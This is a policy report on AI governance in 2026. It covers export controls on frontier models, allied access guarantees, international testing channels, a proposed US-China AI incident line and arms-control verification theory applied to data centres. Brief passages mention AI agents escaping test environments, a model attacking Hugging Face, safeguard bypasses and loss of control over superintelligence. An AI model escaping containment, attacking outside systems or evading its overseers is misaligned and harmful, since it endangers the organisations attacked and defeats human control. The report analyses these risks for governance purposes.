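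The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reasons for the order. Citing Reuters, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter raised concerns that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said the concern was a possible way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, called the problem narrow, and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and unwilling to address the concerns. The government had published no criteria for such an order that outsiders could use to judge these claims.

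Access returned in stages:

- **26 June:** Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.
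- **30 June:** Commerce dropped the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
- **1 July:** Fable 5 became available abroad again, with tighter safeguards.

The end of the licence requirement did not guarantee allies access to later models. In September the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. Such a request needs no legal basis and leaves allies with no formal decision to challenge.

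### Security and guaranteed access

Governments have a good security reason to be able to act quickly. A foreign intelligence service can use a model without stealing its weights if it can open an account, as a group linked to the Chinese state did with Anthropic's coding agent in 2025. If the service also knows a way round the safeguards, it can use the model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. The model remains open to this misuse if a government spends two months consulting its allies before acting.

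But nationality doesn't reliably identify dangerous users. An American criminal could use the same bypass, and a Russian officer could use an account in somebody else's name. Pausing Fable 5 for everyone until Anthropic repaired the safeguard would have had the same immediate effect as export controls, with a clear condition for ending the pause. Commerce probably chose export controls because it had no general power to order a pause. The restriction also delays access to similar capabilities for only a limited time, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits by August.

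Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned about the countries that lost access. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, so almost every other state depends on a foreign company and that company's government. In June, allies learned they could lose a model within days, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

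#### What a guarantee would contain

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate standing assurances, as they do for energy and defence supplies. A producer state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt certain allied users and offer remedies to those who lose access anyway.

Advance consultation is the hardest of these to reconcile with security, because each day of notice gives attackers another day to use the model. Exemptions are easier to reconcile. The list attached to the 26 June letter shows that Commerce can approve named organisations, and the department could prepare a list of allied cyber agencies, hospitals and power companies before the next emergency. With that list, a company could keep serving these users while cutting off everyone else.

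Even a written guarantee would be only partly credible. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. A guarantee might not prevent similar duplication in AI, but it would give allies time to plan and make an arbitrary cut-off more embarrassing.

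#### Open models as insurance

In case a guarantee fails, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably one in each producer country, and an open-weight model as a fallback. States should store the weights themselves, since a government can close a download site too. They also need the hardware to run the model. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors. States should also regularly practise switching to the fallback model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adequate national capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for trying to train frontier models.

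Downloaded open-weight models provide a fallback for many defensive tasks, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, but they become outdated as attackers' tools improve. Most of the best open models come from China. The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing future ones, and the US government could press its allies not to use them. In either case, a country that had already downloaded the weights would keep a working system.

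Woodward and Rogoyski argue that export controls on software can do real harm even if they always leak, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s, because a control can fail slowly and leave a state without frontier models for months. They also argue that what happened in June could recur, because governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. They admit to generalising from a single case. The September request suggests that they were right about the government's willingness to restrict allies, although the government used a different tool. On 16 November Commerce also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, so it is still trying to control services as well as goods.

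### Information channels that already exist

States without their own frontier developers also need to know what the models can do. Several international arrangements provide some of this information:

| Channel | What goes in | Who sees it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AISI-CAISSI testing | Access to a model, sometimes before its release | Testers at both institutes; developers, who may get the details | Scores and a general account |
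| International network of AI institutes | Test methods and whatever results members choose to share | Member institutes | Joint exercises and advice on testing |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Mostly published research | A large group of experts; government representatives, who comment on drafts | A public report about once a year |
| UN scientific panel | Existing research and the members' expert judgment | 40 experts | A yearly summary for governments |
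| UN Global Dialogue | Statements and experiences | Governments, companies and civil society | Public discussion and a summary |

**Joint testing** produces the most detailed evidence about individual models. In July 2026 the two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before its planned release of the weights. Other governments could use the scores to prepare, but had only the published version unless one of the institutes told them more. Testing stops if a developer or the US government refuses access. An order to stop publishing, like the one CAISSI reportedly received in 2026, can also keep finished results from other countries.

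The international network began in 2024 with institutes or equivalent offices from nine countries and the European Union, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. Members compare how they run the same tests, which is useful because small differences in method can change a model's score. In 2025, for example, they published a joint exercise on testing AI agents in several languages. The network has no power to obtain a model or make members share their findings. A member that learned about a dangerous ability under a confidentiality agreement with the developer might be unable to tell the others.

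The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence for governments without recommending particular policies. It gives ministers in countries without an AI institute an account that no single company wrote. But it relies mainly on public evidence, and its yearly schedule makes it slow to cover new developments. The second edition appeared in February 2026, two months before Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do. Shorter updates between editions reduce the delay, but they can't include findings that a company hasn't released.

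Of the international channels, the UN bodies have the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members serve as individuals, its mandate excludes military AI, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution scheduled Dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogues give countries with no frontier developer a place to raise their concerns, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a model or demand a company's records. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, while China says the UN should have the central role in governing AI.

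Later that month, at a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration calling for secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah (2026).

#### The San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration, signed on 15 November 2026, is mainly about protecting information. It is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

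The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration want to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software and knowledge whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Critical infrastructure includes assets such as ports, communications networks and energy systems. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* quotes a passage that also covers "unauthorised exposure of the data" flowing through this infrastructure.

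Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that five working groups will coordinate the work and that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The signatories may therefore exchange information about how to protect chips, knowledge and infrastructure. The commitments reported so far don't require anyone to share safety test results, and they concern keeping technology from hostile actors rather than keeping American models available to allies. Allies could still use the working groups to ask for the access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, and they would have a reasonable case because they are promising to help protect the technology.

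An editorial in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, welcomed the declaration but called for rigorous testing and independent safety assessments. Pax Silica may be an awkward forum for agreeing on such measures. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that nearly three dozen countries signed another declaration under the same initiative in June, committing themselves to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

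### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China are building a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered the attack and retaliate. With a quick message, the US government could explain what had happened and help the power company stop the intrusion. The message would be most useful if both governments had already agreed how to send, check and answer it.

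#### What the two governments have agreed

American officials announced plans for an incident line before President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary published shortly before the White House issued its fact sheet, reported that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House then said that the leaders had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

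The two governments have issued separate accounts of the arrangement that use different terms, though this difference matters little by itself. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was ready to continue talking to the United States through an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He also emphasised the UN's central role.

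The accounts also differ on whether the dialogue has begun. Wallstreetcn reports that when a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the first meeting, another Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge. But UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* describes a first session in September, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, at which the two sides agreed to create the channel. It gives 27 November as the date of the next session.

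Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected both sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country would use the channel to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which cites the official text. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

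Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A general principle about human control doesn't settle what each side must report or to whom.

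#### What counts as a serious incident

The public statements don't define a serious incident, say who would staff the channel or explain what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Each possible threshold would produce very different alerts:

| An alert is due when | What it would have covered in 2026 | Main drawback |
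|---|---|---|
| A model causes harm in the other country | Probably none of the publicly known cases | The warning comes only after harm has begun |
| A model breaks into any outside organisation | The attack on Hugging Face | Each side learns about the other's security failures |
| A model escapes its test environment, even without harm | OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in May and June | Many alerts would concern minor events |
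| A developer discovers a new dangerous ability | Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws | It reveals how far ahead a country is |

A sensible first agreement might cover any incident that has reached the other country or could plausibly do so soon. It would include an uncontrolled agent that is still active on the internet, even if it has attacked only American companies so far. It would leave out most laboratory mishaps and new abilities, which governments have more reason to keep secret. The two sides could widen the agreement's scope once they had used the channel a few times.

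Bessent's description raises another problem, because it covers incidents involving a country's own models. If a criminal in Brazil runs a Chinese open-weight model on his own computers and attacks an American bank, the developer and the Chinese government may know nothing about it. The United States would probably know more than China. Either side would therefore need to be able to use the channel to report an attack and ask the other for help.

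#### Who answers and what happens next

Economic officials lead the dialogue, and UDN reports that the two sides are preparing the talks within their existing trade consultations. These officials can speak for their governments, but the people on duty would also need to understand computer security, be available at night, and have authority to send a first message without waiting for a minister. On the American side, CAISSI has people who know how to test models, while the security agencies have more experience responding to cyberattacks.

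Linking the channel to trade talks gives it senior support but also exposes it to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government issued its restrictions on remote access to chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Either side might suspend the channel to show displeasure. China set a precedent in military communications in February 2023, when it declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments could reduce this risk by having technical staff run the channel and test it every week, even during disputes between their leaders.

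An alert could initially cover only which systems an agent had reached and when, whether it was still active, and whom to contact. A description of the flaw could be withheld until it was fixed, as in coordinated disclosure, and the model's weights and training methods would stay secret. Even from a short alert, a rival would learn that a company's controls had failed and could look for the same weakness elsewhere. The governments should therefore agree in advance on who may see an alert and whether intelligence agencies may exploit it, though neither could easily check that the other was complying.

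Governments also need to decide whether sending an alert counts as admitting responsibility. A government that expects an alert to lead to a demand for compensation, or to sanctions on one of its companies, will be slower to send it. Treating the first message as a warning rather than an admission would help, and the recipient could still investigate and seek compensation later.

A state could also lie by reporting an attack it had ordered as an accident involving an uncontrolled model. The recipient would want evidence, such as activity logs from before the attack, but that evidence might expose how the developer tests or monitors its models. An alert can therefore calm a crisis without establishing what happened. The sender could make its alert more believable by promptly stopping the model and answering technical questions.

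#### Whether either government would know

Governments can share only the information they have, and a commentary in Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, argues that frontier companies in both countries are not providing what the channel needs. In the United States, no federal law expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents and dangerous abilities to the government. The White House accord sets no deadline for telling regulators about safety problems. The Super Intelligence Force is developing a way for companies to report incidents, but it is not a regulator.

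State laws fill little of the gap, since California said that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give a company 72 hours to report an incident. If the company used all of that time and officials took two more days to decide what to tell Beijing, the warning would arrive five days after the company discovered the incident, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days.

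The Chinese government can put more pressure on its companies, but this doesn't guarantee good information. A developer first has to notice that something has gone wrong, and its staff may be afraid to report a failure that would embarrass the authorities. Officials may also prefer to investigate before telling a rival.

These are reasons to fix domestic reporting, but the channel could be useful even before that happens. Companies sometimes report voluntarily, victims notice attacks, and intelligence agencies may discover them on their own. If the United States saw an unexplained attack coming from a Chinese company's servers, it could ask the Chinese government about it, even if that government didn't yet know of the attack. For faster warnings, each government would need a company contact who could reach it within hours and a rule that the first report may be incomplete.

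### An agency and conditions on market access

More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for greater coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarizes a Project Syndicate commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. The weakest version of such an agency would collect incident reports, compare test methods and help countries that have no testers. A stronger one could set minimum standards or inspect developers. The weakest version could start without the United States or China as members, but it would then have little information beyond what companies and those two governments chose to share.

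LaForge and Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU jointly require safety tests before release and independent audits, without waiting for the US government. Companies that refused would lose access to all of these countries' markets. The countries would also share test facilities and a system for monitoring incidents, and could agree on a common plan before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

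The proposal depends on the countries acting together. Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year from the group, including $100 million from one small member. If testing delays a new model by a month, the developer loses at most about $1 billion in sales to the group, much less than it would lose by leaving those markets. If the small country acted alone, the developer might leave that market rather than reveal anything sensitive, because its revenue would barely change.

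Middle powers might also act as intermediaries between the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that when the great powers cannot credibly check each other's abilities or promises, technically capable states that both sides trust could certify and audit AI systems for them. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. All three have since signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, which may make them less acceptable to Beijing. They could still be useful as part of a larger group that included countries closer to China.

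#### Sovereignty

Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Under this policy, the United States would not support an agency that could order an American company to stop training a model. Other states may also be reluctant to give a foreign body authority over a technology they use for defence.

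Market conditions are easier to defend on this point. A country that requires tests before a company may sell there is exercising its sovereignty, as it does with medicines and cars, without telling the company what to do elsewhere. The US government might still treat the rule as an attack on American business and respond with tariffs, so the participating countries would have to agree on how to support any member the US singled out.

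#### Unequal access

An international agency could leave existing inequalities in place. If only the richest members could afford skilled testers, the others would receive conclusions they couldn't check. States with frontier developers could also give friends good access and critics very little.

Sharing the cost would help with the first problem. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and the staff for it cost tens of millions of dollars a year. If a centre cost $50 million a year and 20 countries paid equally, each would pay $2.5 million. Larger economies could pay more, and staff from every member could take part in the tests. Members would also need to agree that a developer's home government couldn't choose which of them saw the results. Some security details would have to stay with a smaller group, but every member could receive the main finding and a description of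 what had been withheld.

#### Enforcement

Conditions on market access don't affect models that a company uses only internally. They also work badly for open models, because users can download the weights from another country. A company could also ignore the conditions, betting that governments wouldn't block a product millions of their citizens relied on. That bet looks reasonable after June 2026, when businesses saw how disruptive it is to lose a model overnight.

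The countries could make the threat more believable by starting with penalties milder than a ban. They could first fine the company, then exclude the model from public contracts, and block new business customers only if the company still refused to cooperate. Existing users would have time to move to another model. The rule could also require companies that sell any model in the group's market to report serious incidents involving the models they keep internal. This would give governments legal leverage over companies that want to keep selling there, though they would still need a way to check whether the reports were complete.

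## Why states resist inspections that would reassure their rivals

To check whether a rival's reports are complete, a government needs access to something the rival controls, such as a data centre or its records. The rival may refuse even if its reports are complete, because an inspector could also learn how to attack the site. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control, and use a mathematical model to work out when it prevents a deal.

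### A deal without inspections

In the model, two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. In each period, state A either offers state B a share or takes costly action against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts, it can then invest in arming. If the investment succeeds, everyone finds out and B can demand a larger share. If it fails, A might not notice the attempt.

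Under a deal, B promises not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. When A has only its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible if and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth today of a payoff of 1 in the next period | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment in arming succeeds | 0.1 |
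| τ | Chance that A detects B's investment | To be found |
| k | Cost to B of investing for one period | 0.2 |
| W | What B could expect from conflict once newly armed | 14 |
| V | What B gets if A catches it and the deal collapses | 6 |
| S | What the deal saves: the total value minus what A and B would get after a collapse | 3 |

The example values are invented. The disputed benefits are worth 1 per period, or 1/(1−δ) = 20 over the whole future. If the deal collapses, A gets 11, B gets 6 and conflict destroys the other 3.

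The right side of the condition is B's temptation to cheat, which is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.56. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, which is 0.285 + 2.565τ, where τ is the probability that A detects cheating in each period. The deal therefore works only if τ is at least 11%. It fails at 5%, where the left side is 0.41, and works at 15%, where the left side is 0.67.

A detection rate of 11% can deter B from cheating, even though B would have about an even chance of arming before A caught it if it kept trying. B would be risking a share worth up to 9 on a gamble that yields either 14 or 6, and it would have to pay for the attempt in every period.

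The required detection rate depends heavily on how fast B can arm. If λ doubles to 0.2 and the other values stay the same, A needs a rate of 33%. This is a problem for AI agreements because a better training method could let a state reach a forbidden capability sooner, and monitoring that was once adequate would no longer deter it.

### How inspections can make a deal impossible

If A can't detect enough on its own, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if neither state trusted the other.

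Real inspections may also show A where B is weak. A deal with inspections must therefore meet the earlier condition and a further one:

1 + δWₐ − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

Here Wₐ is what A could expect from conflict while B is open to inspection. The left side adds what A could get by attacking to what B could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If the sum is more than the total value available, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal. V is still 6 here because B is closed to inspection again.

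With the example values, the deal fails once Wₐ exceeds about 13.4. The table compares inspections that reveal a little with inspections that reveal a lot:

| | Mild exposure | Severe exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A's value from conflict while B is open | 12 | 14 |
| B's value from conflict while it is open | 5.5 | 4 |
| Detection rate needed to deter secret arming | 17% | 33% |
| Left side of the new condition (limit: 20) | 18.7 | 20.6 |
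| Result | A deal is possible | No deal, even with perfect detection |

In the severe case, A won't accept less than 14, because it could get that by attacking. B won't accept less than about 6.6, because it could get that by expelling the inspectors and arming. These minimums add up to about 20.6, but there is only 20 to share. The required detection rate also rises as B becomes more exposed, because conflict then destroys less, so the deal saves less.

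In the main version of the model, only B can arm, but Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both states can. They also assume that A never gets a false alarm. A modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change much, but a high rate would make deals harder, because A might punish B for something it hadn't done. The rate could easily be high with AI, since permitted commercial training may look much like forbidden training.

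The model also assumes that both states know all these values. In practice, each has to guess how much an inspection would reveal and how much the other side fears it.

### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to find out whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed many inspections, and the United States invaded in 2003.

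American intelligence could not determine without inspectors whether Iraq still had banned weapons programmes. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The inspectors wanted to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

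In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all of Iraq's obstruction happened at sites connected with Saddam's security, but senior American officials thought it showed that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That seems too confident, because it assumes that the United States would have accepted proof of Iraq's disarmament and left in power a ruler it was trying to remove. Their evidence that Iraq feared the inspections themselves is much stronger, since Iraq had no weapons left to hide.

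### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships from 1922 until the mid-1930s without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships.

Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men. Allied supervision of defeated Germany had shown that inspections could work, but Britain refused to accept them at home. It feared that inspectors would reveal how dangerously low its military stocks had fallen, and that France would then stop believing its promise of protection against Germany. The United States worried that inspections would teach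 Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

Britain was hiding weakness from a friendly country. A state might similarly refuse to open its data centres to inspectors because they are less capable than its allies and rivals believe.

### The Cold War

A 1951 CIA report described a trade-off in which more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. Most later agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

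The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but they agreed to limit missiles in the SALT I talks of the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes it to missiles having become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but military and civilian rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 most of the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. If the second explanation is right, governments could make an AI agreement easier to monitor by keeping regulated work in separate buildings, without waiting for better sensors.

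The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 included inspections because the missiles it banned were small and mobile enough to evade detection by satellite. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them in its own factories. In later talks, negotiators settled on access to one production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was a banned type but revealed no technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to think that their generals' objections were more about hiding incompetence than protecting military power.

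The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The severity of the trade-off is also hard to measure independently of what governments said about it, and a government that dislikes a treaty can use the risk of spying as an excuse to reject it. Saddam's recordings and the Admiralty's internal papers are better evidence than public statements because the speakers and writers didn't expect rivals to hear or read them.

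### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe use two features of a technology to explain how severe the trade-off will be. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets an inspector might see. They applied this to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time:

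| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology and modern satellites: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last category the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to prove that the Shuttle wasn't a weapon.

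Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too, because any sign of a military purpose would be buried in a system's code, and states would not want rivals to read code that they also use elsewhere. But an agreement about data centres need not cover every use of AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the large chip clusters used for frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology. These clusters are big industrial installations that need a lot of power and cooling, but the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, spies and soldiers.

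Where a data centre falls on this scale therefore depends on what the agreement limits. A cap on the number of very large data centres would be fairly close to the warship treaties, since satellites could do much of the counting. Checking a limit on the size of individual training runs would require records of how the chips were used, which could reveal a company's methods and a state's military workload. A ban on training models for military purposes would be firmly in the dead zone, because a general-purpose model can serve both military and civilian users.

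Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use such technologies rather than what they possess. A ban on using AI agents to attack hospitals, for example, would require no access to anyone's data centre. But other states could respond only after an attack.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks the difficulties of checking an AI agreement make one another worse. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. The loop works like this:

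1. The inspected state fears spying and restricts what the monitors may see.
2. With less evidence, the other state becomes less certain that its rival is complying.
3. Opponents of the deal use the doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, with each round one state demands more detection and the other tolerates less openness. Two states that could have made a deal at the start might no longer be able to.

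AI increases how much a rival can learn from an inspection. A monitor could combine reports on chip use with satellite images, hiring and power consumption to work out when a company will finish its next model. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could infer from the data it hands over today. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that new monitoring technology helps arms control only under certain conditions, such as when a state can verify for itself that its rival is collecting only what they agreed on.

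Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could tolerate rather than on the science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

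This example supports Daley's view that politics determines how much proof is enough, but it doesn't show that the loop is inevitable. The loop reversed in the 1980s, when the Americans asked for less access and the Soviets feared it less. Daley hopes only to slow the loop. He recommends that both countries test monitoring methods together before negotiating, measure what information the methods leak, and have a trusted panel assess possible ways of cheating. Similar scientific work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took two decades, which would be far too long for AI.

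It would also help to agree early on how large a violation has to be before it matters. A negotiator who knows that an 11% detection rate is enough can reject a demand for 50%. Nobody has reliable figures for AI, though, so opponents can always say the standard is too low.

### When knowing about rivals increases risk

Monitoring may also reveal how close a rival is to an important advance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which such knowledge can make everyone less safe. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. A more careful winner is less likely to cause a disaster, which would harm every team.

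A version with two teams shows the effect. Suppose each team's capability and care range from 0 to 1, all capabilities are equally likely, and the winner's care is the probability that its AI is safe. Each team thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster.

- If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each does best by setting its care at 0.5. The risk of disaster is 50%.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A team at 0.8 facing one at 0.7 sets its care at 0.1, and the risk is 90%. A team at 0.9 facing one at 0.2 can set its care at 0.7, and the risk is 30%. The average over all possible pairs is 67%.

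But the average is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability. In this version, then, the extra risk comes from teams learning their own capability, which governments can hardly prevent. Also learning the rival's capability makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer.

The result also depends on the strong assumptions that teams choose their level of care once, can't agree to slow down, and face no penalty for recklessness except a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models development over many rounds, with the main risk falling on the developer that cuts corners. A careful developer can then benefit from its rival's failure, so caution is less of a disadvantage.

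*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can agree to slow down. Rivals learn about a company's internal AI systems only after a delay, and a longer delay lets a company that breaks the agreement build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Earlier disclosure therefore makes a slowdown easier to sustain in the paper's model.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. The finding in the title suggests that telling a company or state it is behind could make it more reckless, though leaders of governments and AI companies might behave differently from the participants.

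Whether disclosing progress in AI is wise depends partly on whether there is an agreement to enforce. News that a rival is close behind may encourage both sides to cut corners if there is no agreement, but it can expose cheating if there is one. A monitoring body could avoid some of the danger by telling each state only whether the other had complied and keeping the details of its progress secret.

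*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. But a government can keep its exact capabilities from a rival without hiding the existence of a dangerous project from its own citizens.

### The case for cooperation

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China should agree not to race to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost all mental work. For the sake of argument, it accepts two assumptions of those who want to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first. It argues that under these assumptions a race could provoke the losing state to attack. It also argues that the winner might lose control of its system, or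 that the few people in charge of it might gain enough power to end democracy.

They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race.

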